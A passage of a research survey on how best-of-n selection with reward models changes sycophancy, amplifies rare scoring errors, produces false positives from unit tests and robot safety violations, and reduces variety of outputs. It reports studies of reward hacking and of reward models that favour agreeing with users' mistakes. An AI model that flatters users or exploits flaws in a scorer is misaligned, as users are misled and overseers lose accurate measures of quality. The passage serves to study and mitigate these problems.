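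In direct comparisons, the reward model scored a convincing endorsement of the user's mistake above a short correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, because the short corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The comparison favoured agreement because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 samples, chosen with a related reward model.

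People had similar trouble when Sharma and colleagues asked them to choose between the endorsements and the explained corrections. Five crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, judged each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More judgements of this kind may not give a reward model the information it needs on hard questions.

### One base policy, two reward models

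In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) kept the base policy fixed and changed the reward model. They sampled feedback on poems from the language model OpenChat-3.5 and selected with n up to 32. Like Sharma and colleagues, they measured the positivity gap, the difference between liked and disliked texts. As n increased, the gap grew with the reward model UltraRM and shrank with Starling-RM.

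They suggest two explanations for the Starling-RM result. Starling-RM was trained only on synthetic preferences, so it may have avoided the human bias towards agreement. But the language model that generated those preferences was itself sycophantic, which weakens this explanation. Starling-RM is also smaller than UltraRM (7 billion parameters against 13 billion), so it may have been unable to learn that sycophantic answers are often preferred. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because UltraRM is both larger and trained partly on human preferences.

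A growing positivity gap doesn't prove that a reward model favours agreement. Suppose the tone of feedback follows a bell curve, with an average half a standard deviation warmer than neutral when the user likes the poem and half a standard deviation colder when the user dislikes it. Suppose also that the reward model scores warmer feedback higher, whatever the user thinks. Selection then makes all three kinds of feedback warmer and less variable. The difference in average tone stays the same, but the overlap shrinks, so the liked version beats the neutral one more often. The positivity gap rises from 28 points at n = 1 to about 54 at n = 32. Rating the tone of each answer on a fixed scale would distinguish this effect from a real preference for agreement.

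This effect can't explain why the gap falls with Starling-RM. The fall suggests that Starling-RM gives higher scores to feedback that depends less on the user's opinion, or to feedback with a moderate tone whatever the user says.

Papadatos and Freedman also tested a correction. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophantic answers inside the reward model. It used about 400 labelled examples. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the original reward R:

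corrected reward = R − λ·S.

They set λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the reward among answers to the same prompt. With this correction, the positivity gap fell as n grew for both reward models, and with Starling-RM it fell faster than without it. In the probe's training data, agreement with a correct statement counted as non-sycophantic, to avoid penalising all agreement. But the selection experiments covered only feedback on poems, so they don't show whether the penalty would also suppress warranted agreement on factual questions.

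Reinforcement learning gave a different result here too. Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 trained on Starling-RM's scores, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. That comparison used only 100 poems, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Splitting the prompts by reward tilt

Best-of-n selects from answers to one prompt, so its effect on sycophancy can differ from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' dataset, in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

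For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. They scored all 128 and calculated the reward tilt of agreement over correction, which was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across three open reward models, which had about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

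They then ran ordinary best-of-n with a different language model and no instructions to agree or disagree. As n grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt.

The covariance formula implies some relationship of this kind, since selection favours whichever answers rank higher. The experiment also found that the tilt carried over from one language model's scripted answers to another's ordinary ones. This suggests that its direction depends largely on the reward model and the prompt, at least within the range of n tested.

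The estimate of 30 to 40% is less certain than the directions. An instruction to agree also makes answers more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues note that the reward models may have favoured that style. They didn't control for length either, and *Reward Bias Substitution* found that answers endorsing the user can be systematically shorter. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing isn't really an error.

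Chance also affects which prompts have a positive estimated tilt. With 64 answers of each kind, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations of the scores, so a prompt with a true tilt near zero could fall in either group.

An average over all prompts can hide both movements. In the following invented example, the agreement rate is 30% on every prompt at n = 1.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Agreement at n = 1 | Agreement at n = 32 |
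|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tilt | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| Negative tilt | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The average doesn't change, although selection has made the model much more sycophantic on the 40% of prompts with a positive tilt. If 50% of prompts had a positive tilt, the average would rise to 32.5%, and if 30% did, it would fall to 27.5%. Two researchers with the same base policy and reward model could therefore report opposite results just because they chose different prompts.

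To look for this, a researcher should group the prompts using one set of answers and measure the drift on another, as Shapira and colleagues did. Grouping the prompts by whether sycophancy rose or fell in the experiment itself would produce one rising group and one falling group even if every change were random.

### Newer reward models and their training data

No published study appears to measure how sycophancy changes with n using a reward model released in 2025 or 2026. The three reward models in Shapira and colleagues' experiment are older. For newer models, the main evidence is how they score answers that agree with the user.

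Fein and colleagues tested correct suggestions as well as the wrong ones that sometimes misled all five of their reward models. The correct suggestions help to distinguish a preference for agreement from general unreliability. Without a suggestion, every model would score 100% in the last column, because the researchers kept only questions where that model had ranked the correct answer first.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's correct answer |
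|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model and DeBERTa favour the user's mistake about equally often, but probably for different reasons. The AllenAI model almost always ranks a correct suggestion first, so it seems to give weight to the user's opinion. On questions it got right without a suggestion, DeBERTa ranks a correct suggestion first only 60% of the time. The extra text seems to disrupt its scoring whether the user is right or wrong, so its 63% may overstate its preference for agreement.

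Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference by deleting a direction associated with agreement from the reward models' internal representations. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. This doesn't contradict Papadatos and Freedman's results with a similar method, because their test on feedback about poems included no correct suggestions and so couldn't detect reduced agreement with them.

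Differences in training data may explain some of the variation between reward models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly human judges favoured agreement in three preference datasets. They used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

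| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of judgements by crowd workers, and Community Alignment collects judgements from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because it appears when the user is right. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Reward models trained on Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment could plausibly move sycophancy in opposite directions on such claims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any to check.

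One study tested language models that score answers against written criteria and can replace a learned reward model. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they used reinforcement learning to train one small Llama model with criteria that rewarded the value and another with criteria that rewarded its opposite. One set of criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

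After 1,000 training steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria rewarded the values and 36.9% when the criteria were reversed. It was higher with the first set of criteria for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily during training. For 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. Criteria that sound harmless can therefore favour sycophancy, though the effect was modest even for values selected to produce it.

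### The starting rate and the limit

The base policy sets the rate of agreement with the user at n = 1. On short factual questions, the reward model largely determines the rate at very large n. If every plausible answer appears in the pool, best-of-n returns the one the reward model scores highest. The rate of sycophancy then equals the share of questions on which the reward model scores the user's mistake highest. Whether sycophancy has risen or fallen by that point depends on its rate at n = 1.

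The following calculation uses the 24% that Fein and colleagues measured for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B and the 58% they measured for the AllenAI model. It assumes that each question has two possible answers, the correct one and the user's mistake, and that the base policy repeats the mistake equally often on every question. Each entry is the percentage of selected answers that repeat the mistake.

| Reward model favours the mistake on | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
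|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% of questions | 10 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| 58% of questions | 10 | 11 | 20 | 47 | 58 |
| 24% of questions | 40 | 28 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| 58% of questions | 40 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 58 |
| 24% of questions | 95 | 93 | 86 | 57 | 27 |
| 58% of questions | 95 | 96 | 92 | 76 | 60 |

When the base policy's sycophancy rate starts at 40%, selecting with one reward model lowers it and selecting with the other raises it, much as Papadatos and Freedman found on poems. When the rate starts at 95%, both eventually lower it, even the reward model that favours the user's mistake on most questions. This resembles Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, where the model was instructed to agree.

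Sycophancy, in the first row, also reverses direction. It falls from 10% to 5% at n = 2 because the reward model scores the correct answer highest on most questions, and a second sample often supplies that answer. By n = 16, most pools also contain the user's mistake, and the reward model selects it on the 24% of questions where the mistake scores highest. An experiment that stopped at n = 4 would show a fall, although sycophancy more than doubles by n = 64.

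Real starting rates also vary widely, from 0.18% to 47.88% unwarranted agreement across the 14 language models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. Adding a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and by as much as 21. This higher starting rate alone could mean that, at large n, a reward model that raises sycophancy in a test without profiles raises it less, or even lowers it, in a product that adds them.

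Much of this starting level may predate any training on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

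On a benchmark of opinion questions, the fine-tuned models already sided with the user 80 to 92% of the time. Selecting among their answers could raise that rate by at most 8 to 20 percentage points, but could lower it by far more. The study's preference training didn't use best-of-n, so the results describe the candidate answers that selection might start from, not the effect of selection.

The experiments show that best-of-n can increase or decrease sycophancy, and that the reward tilt on a prompt helps predict which. They don't support a general figure for how much sycophancy changes with n, because the change depends on the reward model, the questions and the base policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two base policies and reporting changes in sycophancy, length and confidence. None of the 30 works it surveys reports all the measurements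 needed to show that a correction succeeded.

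## Rare scoring errors that only large pools expose

Even a small pool usually contains answers that differ in length, bold text and agreement with the user. If a reward model overvalues one of these traits, the error already changes which answers are selected at n = 4 or n = 16. Many reward models share these biases because they learn from similar preference data. A reward model can also make idiosyncratic errors, which other reward models mostly don't make. For example, it might give a very high score to an answer that has nothing to do with the question. If the base policy rarely writes such answers, the error has almost no effect until n is large.

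Some idiosyncratic errors are common. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) reports that some reward models prefer short answers even when the question needs a deeper explanation. Most pools contain a relatively short answer, so this preference can affect even best-of-2. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that Skywork-V2-8B prefers three spaces between words. Language models hardly ever write that way, so this preference would matter only in an enormous pool.

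### How large the pool has to be

Suppose the reward model always ranks a certain type of bad answer first, and one answer in 1,000 is of that type. Such an answer appears, and therefore wins, in 1.6% of pools at n = 16, 23% at n = 256 and 98% at n = 4,096. In a test with 128 prompts, it would win about twice at n = 16 and 29 times at n = 256. A researcher who read the winners at n = 16 could easily dismiss the two bad ones as flukes.

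An overrated answer also has to outscore the best ordinary answer, which gets harder as n grows. In the calculation below, ordinary scores follow a bell curve, and every overrated answer gets the same score, measured in standard deviations above the ordinary average.

| Score of the overrated type | n = 16 | n = 256 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1.6% | 16% | 0.4% |
| +4 | 1.6% | 22% | 86% |
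| Always first | 1.6% | 23% | 98% |

At n = 4,096, about five or six ordinary answers score above +3, so the milder error is again almost never selected. Selection from very large pools therefore favours the most extreme errors.

A reward model may also have many types of rare error. If there are 50 types, each affecting 1 in 10,000 answers, then 72% of pools contain at least one affected answer at n = 256. If affected answers always beat ordinary ones and each type wins equally often, each type makes up only about 1.4% of the selected answers. Measuring one trait at a time would show almost no drift, even though most of the selected answers won because of scoring errors.

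### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of a winning score depends on the particular reward model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. An extra term in the training objective kept the scores centred near zero so they could be compared between models.

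Each reward model selected answers by best-of-n, and the others scored its choices. The table gives the average scores for the largest models on TL;DR, the task of summarising Reddit posts.

| n | Selector's own score | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs | Gap between selector and other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 1.245 | 1.159 | 0.150 |
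| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 | 0.267 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 0.426 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 0.532 |

As n grows, the selector's score for the sample it picks rises faster than the scores other models give that sample. Models from the selector's pretraining run give scores between the selector's and those of models from other runs, so they share some of the selector's errors that models from other runs don't.

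The gap can widen without rare errors. If every score is the answer's true quality plus random noise, the highest-scoring answer is usually both better than average and overrated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this a form of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value. It defines a scorer's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, that share of the winner's lead over the average score reflects true quality at every n, so the overestimate grows only because the lead does.

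The TL;DR results fit this account closely. From n = 1 to n = 2, the selector's score rises by 0.636, and the score from reward models with other pretraining runs rises by 76% as much. The percentage is the same from n = 1 to n = 64. It should have fallen if rare, extreme errors had started to determine which answers were selected in the larger pools. It did fall by 2 to 3 percentage points with the two smaller sizes of reward model, so rare errors may have played a small part there. The experiment had little chance of detecting a larger effect, because only 6% of pools of 64 contain an answer that occurs once in 1,000 samples.

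The 76% doesn't measure real improvement either. All 25 reward models learned from the same preference data, so any bias they share raises the numbers in every column of the table.

The reward models also often ranked different answers first. At n = 16, two of the largest models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to the same TL;DR summary 40% of the time, and to the same reply 44% of the time on Helpfulness, a dialogue task. Random choices would match 6% of the time. On TL;DR, agreement fell to 26% at n = 64. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a large pool may contain several nearly equal summaries separated by tiny differences in score.

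### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If five reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should keep most overrated answers from being selected. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of about one point, and one of the five models overrates an answer by 4 points. The average overrates it by only 0.8 points, which isn't enough for it to win in a large pool. If all five models overrate it by 4 points, so does the average.

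Eisenstein and colleagues give two examples from real dialogues. In one, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the rest of the ensemble could correct it. In the other, every model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user.

They also tested best-of-n with ensembles of five T5 reward models. They used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the selected answer beat one from the base policy.

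| Selector (largest models) | TL;DR, n = 64 | Helpfulness, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could have shared the ensembles' biases. However, a PaLM 2 model that wasn't trained on this data also rated the single reward models significantly worse than the ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of using different pretraining runs was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

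The researchers used reinforcement learning to examine which reward-model errors ensembles fail to remove. In the Helpfulness preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training, the share of outputs formatted as lists rose to roughly 50% with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. On TL;DR, training on the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest sequence they shared with the original post. These results reveal biases that the reward models share, but not how far best-of-n would amplify them.

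Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the difference with a simple model. They write reward model j's error on an answer as c + u_j, where c is the part that all the models share and u_j is specific to model j. If these parts are independent, the average of J models has error variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent models would. Averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as averaging two independent models.

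Disagreement between the models depends only on the u terms, because c cancels when we compare their scores. A unanimous high score can therefore mean that an answer is excellent or that every model has made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a similar point about panels of judges, which may all prefer wordy answers or familiar phrasing.

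Detecting errors that all the reward models share requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings or a test of correctness. A single noisy measure can mislead because its mistakes look the same as shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show that two measures with independent errors solve this problem. An exact test of correctness and an unrelated judge would be a better pair than two similar language models.

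They also prove a limit on how much selection can overstate quality. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · log n)

on average, where v measures the spread of the errors. This grows slowly, by only 41% between n = 16 and n = 256. For errors that follow a bell curve, v equals the variance, but it has to be much larger when errors are rare and extreme. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 points and scores the rest perfectly. The variance of its errors is just 0.1, which would give a limit of 1.3 points at n = 4,096. If the overrated answer wins whenever it is present, the actual average is 9.8 points. For the formula to hold here, v has to be about 7.2. A small average error on ordinary answers is therefore no guarantee that a reward model is safe to use with large pools.

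### Overrated solutions and robot actions

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the accuracy of answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in pools of up to 512. It selected answers with a reward model trained on OpenAssistant data.

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
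| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong solution first out of 1,000. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct answer is the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The solution numbers its steps and defines its variables, but it halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's and gets 50 pounds. It also leaves out the required final line. For another question, the same reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted solution 976th out of 1,000.

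The laundry example combines a common trait, detailed working, with a specific mistake that the reward model missed. It is hard to say which kind of error caused the overall decline. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other small reward models, which suggests a shared preference for elaborate solutions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing final lines rather than faulty reasoning.

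The results from Yano and colleagues seem more consistent with rare scoring errors. On the problems they classed as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was 15.7% at n = 32 and 14.2% at n = 2,048, then fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192. Their pools came from 10,000 stored answers per problem, so a single wrong answer with the highest score could cause such a late fall. The same pattern would appear if they had selected the problems where the highest-scoring answer happened to be wrong.

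Overrated candidates are easier to identify when researchers introduce the scorer's errors themselves. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated robot. At each decision, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress on the task, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. To make the simulator's predictions inaccurate, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They could then rescore the chosen sequence with the accurate simulator.

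Some chosen actions looked safe in the inaccurate simulator but broke a safety rule in the accurate one, for example by touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. As n grew, the number of these actions rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. With noisy positions, it rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. The selection rule used with noisy positions never chose an action predicted to be unsafe, so it made no choice when every candidate looked unsafe. This happened at 268 decisions at n = 5 and none at n = 75. Part of the increase from 95 to 161 may therefore come from difficult situations in which the rule made a choice only at larger n.

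Selection still helped slightly overall. Across all 60 test cases and the three kinds of simulator inaccuracy, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75, and the share that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With the accurate simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. Larger pools contained better actions, but also more dangerous ones that the inaccurate simulator couldn't detect.

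Some individual tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan using noisy positions, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 at n = 5 to 0.196 at n = 75, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The researchers chose this task because it showed the effect clearly, so it isn't typical.

### Checkers that only accept or reject

Some scorers, such as a set of unit tests, only pass or fail each candidate. If several candidates pass, best-of-n picks one of them at random. A false positive, meaning a wrong answer that passes, can't outrank a correct answer that also passes. Accuracy on a single prompt therefore levels off as n grows, instead of falling as it can when a scorer rates a wrong answer above the correct ones.

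Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give the level it approaches. If a share p of the base policy's answers are correct, and the checker accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

The denominator is the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and the numerator is the share that are both accepted and correct. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting correct ones only slows progress towards 100%. If it also accepts some wrong answers, rejecting correct ones lowers the limit too, because p in the formula becomes the share of answers that are both correct and accepted. The table shows this for a base policy that is right 20% of the time.

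| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 52% | 71% | 71% |
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 42% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 36% | 54% | 56% |

Real checkers can be much less strict. Agrawal and colleagues report results for models that judge each step of a solution separately. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. These per-step rates can't be used directly in the formula, because a complete solution has many steps and the checker has to accept them all.

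Accuracy levels off on each prompt, but false positives can still become more common across a set of prompts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this with programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the tests in the HumanEval benchmark, then checked those programs with the far more extensive tests of HumanEval+. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because easy tasks were solved within a few tries and later accepted programs came mostly from hard tasks.

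An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 60% of programs are correct on the easy half of the tasks and 0.1% on the hard half. On both halves, another 1% of programs are wrong but pass. At n = 1, about 3% of accepted programs are wrong, and nearly all accepted programs come from easy tasks. At n = 64, about half of the hard tasks also have a passing program, and 32% of accepted programs are wrong. As n grows further, the share of tasks with a passing program approaches 100%, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong approaches 46%.

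Weaker language models produced more false positives in the experiment. For some of them, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could make them as accurate as that single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the false positives. Most contained errors of logic or failed on unusual inputs. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. False positives also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did, although the tests didn't check these.

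## Loss of variety and convergence on a few templates

Variety, unlike length or correctness, can only be measured by comparing several best-of-n outputs. Variety within a prompt is how much the selected answers differ across repeated best-of-n runs on the same prompt. Variety across prompts is how much the answers to different prompts differ in their openings, structure and phrasing. A template is an opening, structure or phrasing that recurs in answers to many prompts.

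Variety among answers to the same question and variety across different questions can change separately. If a reward model favoured river metaphors for time and fire metaphors for love, a question about either topic would get much the same answer every time, but answers about time would still differ from answers about love. A reward model that favours answers opening with "Great question!" makes answers to unrelated questions more alike, even if their content varies.

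Neither kind is the same as variety among the candidates. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction and measures variety across prompts at n = 2. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, rose slightly, from 0.100 to 0.103 in one configuration and from 0.103 to 0.106 in another. But best-of-2 applies very little selection, and slightly shorter answers could produce the same rise, because the ratio falls as text gets longer.

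### Three measures of variety

The simplest measure counts repeated phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words (this n is unrelated to the number of candidates). *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) defines distinct-n in the usual way, as the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance, so researchers often adjust the score for length.

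Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings.

A more direct method sorts the answers into groups by their main idea and counts the groups. Rare ideas shouldn't count as much as common ones, so Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, use the effective number of ideas,

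exp(−Σ p log p),

where p is the share of answers that express each idea. Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one idea has 70% of the answers and three others have 10% each, the effective number is 2.6.

These measures can give conflicting results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 language models for metaphors, then asked again, telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. An embedding measure of the variety in the pooled answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. In *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a model was trained on its own output for nine generations, and the distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores barely moved. On the same texts, a measure of how many different items occur fell by 0.81 bits, while a measure of how unlikely two random items are to match rose by 0.94 bits. A study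 that reports a single score could therefore miss a large change.

### When the highest-scoring answers look alike

The share of winners that come from the top 1% of answers by reward is 1 − 0.99^n, which rises from 15% at n = 16 to 92% at n = 256. At large n, the winners are therefore about as varied as the top 1%. If those answers differ from each other as much as ordinary answers do, selection removes almost no visible variety.

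In this invented example, the base policy uses four templates equally often for one prompt. One reward model tends to score template A higher, so A makes up 94% of the top hundredth of responses by reward, and the other three templates make up 2% each. A second reward model scores all four templates alike, so each has a 25% share at every level of reward. As in the earlier examples, the shares are constant within the top hundredth and within the rest.

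| n | Share of A, reward favours A | Two runs give the same template | Effective number, reward favours A | Effective number, indifferent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 35% | 26% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 57% | 39% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 89% | 79% | 1.6 | 4.0 |

At n = 16, the loss of variety is too small for most experiments to detect, but by n = 256, outputs selected with the same reward model and base policy have lost most of their variety.

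Selection can also add variety. If the base policy used template A for 85% of its answers and the other three for 5% each, the effective number of templates would be 1.8 at n = 1. If the highest-scoring 1% of answers contained all four equally, the effective number would rise to nearly 4 at n = 256.

Even the indifferent reward model narrows the set of exact texts. If every possible answer to a prompt were equally likely and no scores tied, the effective number of texts would shrink by a factor of e^KL, where KL is the divergence of best-of-n from the base policy. That factor is about 6 at n = 16 and 95 at n = 256. This hardly matters for an answer of several paragraphs, because there are so many possible texts that dividing their number by 95 still leaves far more than anyone will ever read. But if the prompt asks for a cat's name, it could leave only one or two.

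Measuring variety within a prompt takes more samples than measuring drift. Reusing one pool of answers works for estimating a trait's average, but overlapping subsets often have the same winner, which makes the winners look more alike than they are. Dividing the pool into separate groups of n answers avoids this. A pool of 4,096 answers gives 16 independent winners at n = 256, or 120 pairs to compare. Measuring variety across prompts takes only one winner per prompt.

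### Kirk and colleagues' comparison

The best-known experiment on this subject is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared three ways of summarising Reddit posts: a supervised model trained to imitate example summaries, best-of-n selection from that model's summaries, and an RL-trained policy that started from the same model. To measure variety within a prompt, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. To measure variety across prompts, they took one summary of each post.

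In the main experiment, which used LLaMA 7B and n = 16, the best-of-n summaries were as varied across prompts as the supervised model's, or slightly more varied, when measured by both distinct phrases and embedding distance. The RL-trained policy's summaries were slightly less varied. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model couldn't fully explain the RL-trained policy's loss of variety.

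An appendix repeats the comparison at n = 64 with five sizes of an older model, OPT. The table gives the scores for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Supervised | Best-of-64 | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases, within a prompt | 0.79 | not measured | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance, within a prompt | 0.45 | not measured | 0.06 |
| Distinct phrases, across prompts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
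| Embedding distance, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

In the OPT results, best-of-n seems to narrow the answers a little. At all five model sizes, the best-of-64 summaries varied less across prompts than the supervised model's, by 0.01 for distinct phrases and 0.01 to 0.03 for embedding distance. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, also fell at every size. The larger n may explain why these results differ from the LLaMA ones, but the models and training data also differed.

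The most striking numbers in the table, the RL-trained policy's 0.07 and 0.06, measure variety within a prompt. This policy wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the supervised model's. The numbers therefore don't show that optimising against a reward model destroys variety in general, although they are sometimes taken as evidence of that. Kirk and colleagues did not measure variety within a prompt for best-of-n.

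The results may not carry over to chatbots either. Kirk and colleagues also applied their measures to general instruction-following models and found no meaningful differences, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs. No later study appears to have measured how either kind of variety changes as n grows into the hundreds, so the evidence for larger n comes from which outputs reward models score highly and what the candidate pools contain.

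### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preference data favours typical text, meaning text that a language model trained on ordinary writing finds likely. They cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. In their model, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = usefulness + α·log π(y | x) + a constant for the prompt,

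where π(y | x) is the probability that a pretrained language model would write the answer. If α is positive, people prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the more typical answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 (each ±0.07), depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

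However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearer or better organised answer may also be more predictable to a language model, so some of the measured preference for typical text could be a preference for good writing.

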